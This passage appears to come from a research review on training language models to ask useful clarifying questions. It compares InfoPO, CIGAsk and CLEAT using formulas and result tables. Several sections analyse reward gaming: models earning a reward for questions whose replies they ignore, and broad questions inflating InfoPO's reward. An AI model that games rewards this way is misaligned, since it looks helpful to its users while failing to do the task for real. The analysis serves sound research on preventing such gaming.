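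How much a model should revise its judgment also depends on how the user talks. "The worst pain ever" should count for less from someone who exaggerates than from someone who plays everything down. In a third task, simulated patients with different styles described their symptoms, and the model judged how urgent each case was. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true style, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly constant as more symptoms came in. Writing the inferred style into the prompt reduced the errors of several models, which suggests that they had the relevant information but weren't using it.

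Taking part in a conversation can also bias a model. Samanta and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Models were less likely to find the poster at fault when they talked with a simulated version of the poster than when they only read the same facts. The larger models mostly corrected this as more evidence came in. The simulated poster's wording may have contributed, but Armstrong's results suggest that the models' own earlier sympathetic messages could also have influenced their later judgments.

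For real clarifying questions, researchers can calculate how a model should revise its answer if they know how often each reply occurs with each possible answer. Kesmen and colleagues did this for their menu interviews, estimating the probability of each possible set of conditions after every reply. When a patient had two conditions, the most probable set after GPT-5.6's questions was correct 61% of the time, while GPT-5.6 itself named the right pair in 17% of its interviews. Like the classifier, the calculation has the advantage of having learned how these synthetic patients are constructed. Comparing the calculated probabilities with GPT-5.6's own after each reply would show which replies the model underweights or overweights.

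## Can training make models ask only when they will use the reply?

Developers commonly train an assistant by showing raters two responses to the same request and adjusting the model towards the one the raters prefer. If one response is a clarifying question, the rater sees the question but not the user's reply or what the model does with it. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes models ask too little, because even a wrong answer can look more helpful than a question. They estimate that over 23% of the real requests they sampled lacked something critical, yet GPT-4 tended to answer anyway or to hedge. Their argument would explain this tendency, but they didn't test it on raters.

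Rating single responses could also cause the opposite problem by rewarding questions whose replies the model ignores. A rater who likes thoughtful questions will reward a model for asking which month the user is going to Oslo, without seeing that it later lists a winter coat for a July trip. Suppose a model ignores every reply and gets half its packing lists right. If a correct list earns 1 point and asking a question earns a bonus of 0.3, the model averages 0.5 points when it doesn't ask and 0.8 when it does. The bonus encourages it to ask every time, whether or not it uses the replies.

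### Judging a question by what happens next

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed judging a clarifying question only after seeing the reply. Their simulated users each want a different answer to the same trivia question, and a clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and is preferred if the scores tie.

Suppose two users mean different sports by "football". A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. A clarifying question scores 1 if the model uses both replies, so training favours asking. If the model ignores the replies, it gives both users the same answer and scores 0.5 again, and the tie goes to the direct answer. Asking therefore pays only if the replies improve the final answers. (When a separate model gives those answers, training favours questions that help that model.)

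Ranking questions this way raised the final scores of three small models by 5.0 to 6.9 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the questions with a reward model, a program trained on millions of single-turn comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. That changed the scores by −0.6 to +2.4 points. This is decent evidence that a question's appeal on its own is a poor guide to its usefulness.

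The method was less successful at teaching models when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. This may be because hints in the simulated users' replies made asking helpful even when the question was unambiguous.

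*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods whose training also goes beyond a single response. CollabLLM includes the turns after a response in its reward, and ACT builds new preference pairs from simulated conversations as the model learns.

### Rewarding questions whose replies change the next step

A small model may fail a long task on every attempt, and then the final result says nothing about which of its questions were good. InfoPO, which Kong and colleagues published in March 2026, adds a reward for each exchange along the way:

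1. The agent asks a question, the user replies, and the agent takes its next step.
2. The method computes the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of that step, given the real reply.
3. It replaces the reply with "No information found." and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. It takes the difference between the logarithms, averages it over the tokens, and credits the result to the question.

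As a formula:

reward = (1/L) Σ_k [ log p(y_k | h, r, y_<k) − log p(y_k | h, ∅, y_<k) ]

Here h is the conversation up to and including the question, r is the reply, ∅ is the placeholder, y_1 to y_L are the tokens of the next step, and y_<k are the tokens before y_k.

Suppose the user replies "July" and the agent searches for "Oslo hotels in July", where each word is one token. The first three words are equally likely after the real reply and after the placeholder. "July" has a probability of 0.9 after the real reply and 0.3 after the placeholder, so the difference in natural logarithms is log 3, or 1.10. The reward is the average difference over the four tokens, or 0.27.

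If the user had already written "Oslo in July", the agent would probably have searched for July even with the placeholder in place of the reply, so a redundant question gets almost no reward. A question whose reply the agent ignores also gets almost none. Because the reward goes to the question and not to the search that follows it, this part of InfoPO trains the agent to ask questions whose replies already change what it does. It doesn't directly train the agent to use replies, so any improvement in how the agent uses them has to come from the separate reward for completing the task.

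Because of the placeholder, the link to mutual information is looser than Kong and colleagues' theorem suggests. If the method added up the differences instead of averaging them over tokens, the average reward would be

I(R;Y|H) + D

where D measures how far the model's outputs after the placeholder are from its average output over all the real replies. D is never negative, and it can account for the entire reward, as it did for Model C in the masking test. Averaging over tokens also matters. A reply that changes one word earns a tenth as much in a 40-word email as in a four-word search.

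A second theorem shows that some dependence on replies is necessary. If the user could mean any of M equally likely things, an agent that is right with probability 1 − δ needs total mutual information of at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. With 12 equally likely months and a 95% success rate, this comes to 3.1 bits. But the dependence isn't sufficient, as Model B showed by packing a coat for July and leaving it out for January.

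Kong and colleagues trained two small models on three benchmarks: UserGym, a set of eight tasks such as planning trips and guessing hidden objects; ColBench, which involves writing code with a simulated user; and τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. Each model made five attempts at a task. The method gave the information reward full weight if all five attempts got the same result, and less weight as the results diverged. Early in training, all five results matched in 31–42% of cases on UserGym and ColBench, and in 76–81% on τ²-Bench.

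| Training | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best rival method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO's information reward alone | 0.312 | 0.319 |

InfoPO's scores are 11% and 16% higher than the best rival's, but on τ²-Bench the improvement was less than two percentage points in every domain. Without a reward for completing the task (last row), one model improved a little and the other got slightly worse, so rewarding the agent when a reply changes its behaviour isn't enough to make the changes useful.

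### Rewarding replies that point to the right answer

CIGAsk, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), rewards a reply for making the correct answer more likely. Because it needs to know that answer, it suits question-answering datasets better than open-ended tasks. A frozen reference model, which doesn't change during training, reads the conversation with and without the reply:

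information reward = 0.3 × [ log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it) ]

One of the examples comes from PACIFIC, the collection of questions about financial tables that Su and Healey also used. A user asks for an operating loss carryforward without saying whether they mean 2018 or 2019. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 before the user says "2019" and 0.8 afterwards. The question then earns 0.3 × log 2, or 0.21. (The method limits the difference in logarithms to between −0.5 and 2.)

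A separate bonus or penalty depends on whether the model asks a question. It gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly. The model also receives up to 1 point for its final answer, based on word overlap with the correct one (F1).

These are the results on PACIFIC for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o playing the user:

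| Version | F1, all requests | F1 when it asked | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to think, ask or answer | 0.481 | 0.418 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the asking bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
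| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The prompted model asked more often on clear requests than on ambiguous ones. It may have been asking out of habit, although a model that couldn't tell the two apart might do the same. After training with CIGAsk, it asked over three times as often on ambiguous requests as on clear ones, and the asking bonus accounts for most of that improvement.

Even so, most of the trained model's questions were probably unnecessary. Only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about 61% of the model's questions were about clear requests. The F1 score when it asked therefore comes mainly from requests that needed no clarification, and is weak evidence of how the model uses replies it needs.

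The same training worked better on a different model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked clarifying questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. By the same calculation, about five in six of its questions were on ambiguous requests. This is the paper's best evidence that training can make a model selective about when it asks.

The paper credits the information reward with making the questions more useful. That may be right, but each result comes from a single training run, and the scores look noisy. Overall F1 is 0.736 with no asking bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus would be worse than none and a medium one much better than both. Chance could therefore explain much of the five-point drop from removing the information reward. Training each version several times would show how much of the drop is due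 to chance.

Without the information reward, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters still learned to ask about as often, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero. The drop is too large to come only from ignoring replies, a habit that a bonus for asking might teach. A model that ignored replies should score about as well after asking as it does without asking, and the fine-tuned 3B model scored 0.543 without asking. Something else must have gone wrong, such as the model failing to give a usable answer after the exchange.

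### Why fine-tuning taught asking in one study and not the other

Fine-tuning means training a model to imitate examples. When Su and Healey fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC dialogues, it learned to ask on 71% of ambiguous turns. In the CIGAsk study, a fine-tuned model from the same family never asked.

CIGAsk's training examples were about 1,300 conversations selected to demonstrate clarification, so the result can't be due to a complete lack of questions in the training data. The paper doesn't explain the result or report how often the examples went straight to an answer. If most turns in this small set were direct answers, the model could have learned that answering was usually right.

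The fine-tuned model may also have had a weak tendency to ask, despite its 0% asking rate. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and training later raised the rate to 87%, so the fine-tuned model must have asked occasionally when researchers sampled its outputs at random. If the test always took the most likely next token, a model with a 20% chance of asking on every request would never ask. Reporting the probability of a question for each request, and the share of training examples that contain one, would probably settle this.

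### How a model could earn the reward without using the reply

InfoPO and CIGAsk both compare a conversation with and without the reply. InfoPO measures the reply's effect on the model under training, whether or not the change is right, while CIGAsk measures how much the reply would help the frozen model, regardless of what the model under training does with it.

| After a helpful reply, the model… | InfoPO's information reward | CIGAsk's information reward | Reward for the final result |
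|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it correctly | High | High | High |
| Changes its output in the wrong direction | High | High | Low |
| Repeats it but doesn't act on it | High | High | Low, unless it guesses right |
| Ignores it completely | About zero | High | Low, unless it guesses right |

CIGAsk can therefore reward a model for asking good questions even if it ignores the replies. In the carryforward example, a model that asks, ignores "2019" and answers wrongly still gets 0.21 for the information and 0.3 for asking. If it answers wrongly without asking, it loses 0.3. The method rescales these amounts before training on them, so they show only which behaviour it favours. The final-answer reward is the only part that favours using the reply. It is worth up to 1 point, which may well be enough to teach the model to use replies, but the paper doesn't swap or mask replies to check whether the trained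 model does so.

CIGAsk also tried computing the reward with the current version of the model being trained instead of a frozen model. F1 when the model asked fell from 0.768 to 0.359, and it asked on only 23% of ambiguous requests. The paper argues that the reward becomes unstable when the model it trains also computes it. This isn't a direct test of InfoPO, though, because the reward still measured the probability of the correct answer, not of the model's next step.

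A model could also earn the information reward by asking the user for the answer itself. CIGAsk prevents this by telling the simulated user that it doesn't know the answer and must never mention a number. The simulated user also pushes back on vague questions, with replies such as "What specifically do you need?" Models sometimes failed by writing both the question and the user's reply, then continuing without waiting for the real one. Removing the asking bonus roughly doubled the rate of failed questions, which also includes cases where the model made a statement instead of asking a question.

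Kong and colleagues checked whether InfoPO encourages broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which might draw long replies that change the next step without supplying a missing fact. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 12% were broad questions and 59% were targeted ones, such as requests for an order number. InfoPO normally reduces the information reward's weight as the results diverge. When the researchers removed this adjustment, broad questions rose to 31%, targeted ones fell to 32%, and conversations grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns on average. Models can therefore game this reward, but balancing it with task success seems to prevent this.

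They also found that the reward was much higher for good actions than for meaningless ones (0.380 against 0.017). But an action counted as "good" if it was a valid, unrepeated tool call or a message that wasn't empty or repeated. If a user said "July" and the agent made a valid booking for January, the booking would count as good. Neither this check nor the one for broad questions would catch an agent that repeats the month and then ignores it.

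### Comparing asking with carrying on

CLEAT, from October 2026, avoids some of these problems by asking whether the exchange improved the result. From the same point in a conversation, the agent completes the task several times after asking a particular question and several times after simply carrying on. The value of the question is

value = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

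This measure bases a question's value on the model's actual output after the reply, while the earlier measure used the best possible output. It therefore can't show which questions a request needs, but it's a good way to decide which questions a particular model should ask.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which two answers are equally likely and the model always gives the same one unless told otherwise, so it is right half the time without a reply. If it uses the reply, it is always right, so the question is worth 0.5, but the question is worth 0 if the model ignores the reply. A question's value can therefore rise as a model gets better at using replies, or fall as it gets better at working without them.

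CLEAT trains a main model on the results of its own runs while training a small controller to predict the value of each possible question. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during the main model's training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests. This fits the idea that the value of a question changes as the main model learns.

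Each comparison is very noisy because the method normally uses only two runs without the question and one or two with it. With two of each and a success rate of about 50%, the standard error is 0.5, which is larger than the value of most useful questions. The controller has to average out this noise over many conversations.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using two benchmarks. IN3 measures whether the model asks when an instruction is vague and how many of the missing requirements it recovers, giving more weight to the important ones. The other benchmark is the half of AskBench that tests questions with missing details.

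| Training | Right about whether to ask (IN3) | Missing requirements recovered (IN3) | Every missing detail obtained (AskBench) | Correct answers (AskBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| ACT | 66.1% | 51.2% | 26.5% | 45.3% |
| CollabLLM | 67.9% | 56.4% | 25.9% | 44.8% |
| InfoPO | 68.2% | 55.9% | 25.1% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 77.5% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
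| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 48.4% |

CLEAT did best on every measure, but its reward on these benchmarks included points for meeting requirements, so training directly encouraged it to recover them. The other methods may not have performed at their best, because rival researchers ran them. CLEAT's 4.4-point lead over fine-tuning in recovered requirements is not much larger than the variation between runs.

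InfoPO raised the share of correct answers on AskBench by 7.6 points, but the model obtained every missing detail only 0.9 points more often, so most of the extra correct answers must have come from something else. The model may have made better use of partial information or become better at guessing and solving problems.

Only part of CLEAT's advantage comes from the controller. On a travel-planning test, the trained model scored 63.7% with the controller and 59.5% when it chose its own questions from the same list of options, compared with 50.5% for fine-tuning, the best alternative. In one travel conversation, a user asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The original model copied this preference into a search that failed, while the trained model chose an itinerary with a single airline. Huang and colleagues selected this example, so it shows only that better use of a reply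 can be part of the improvement.

CLEAT can still reward a question when the content of the reply didn't help. As in a masking test, the runs with and without the question differ in whether there was any exchange at all. If asking about the month makes a model plan more carefully whatever the user says, the question gets credit for the improvement. It would also get credit if a simulated user volunteered extra facts that helped.

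A stronger reward, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' method, would require the same question to work for different users. Training could pair a user going to Oslo in January with one going in July, start both conversations with the same request and question, and reward the model only if both users get a suitable list. The same model would have to ask the question and write the lists. If a list counts as suitable when it correctly includes or leaves out a coat, Model A, which uses the replies, would earn this reward about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Model C, which nearly always packs a coat, would earn it about 5% of the time, and Model B, which gets the months backwards, about 0.25%. Every training example would need a second conversation, but CLEAT already runs five continuations from each point it studies.
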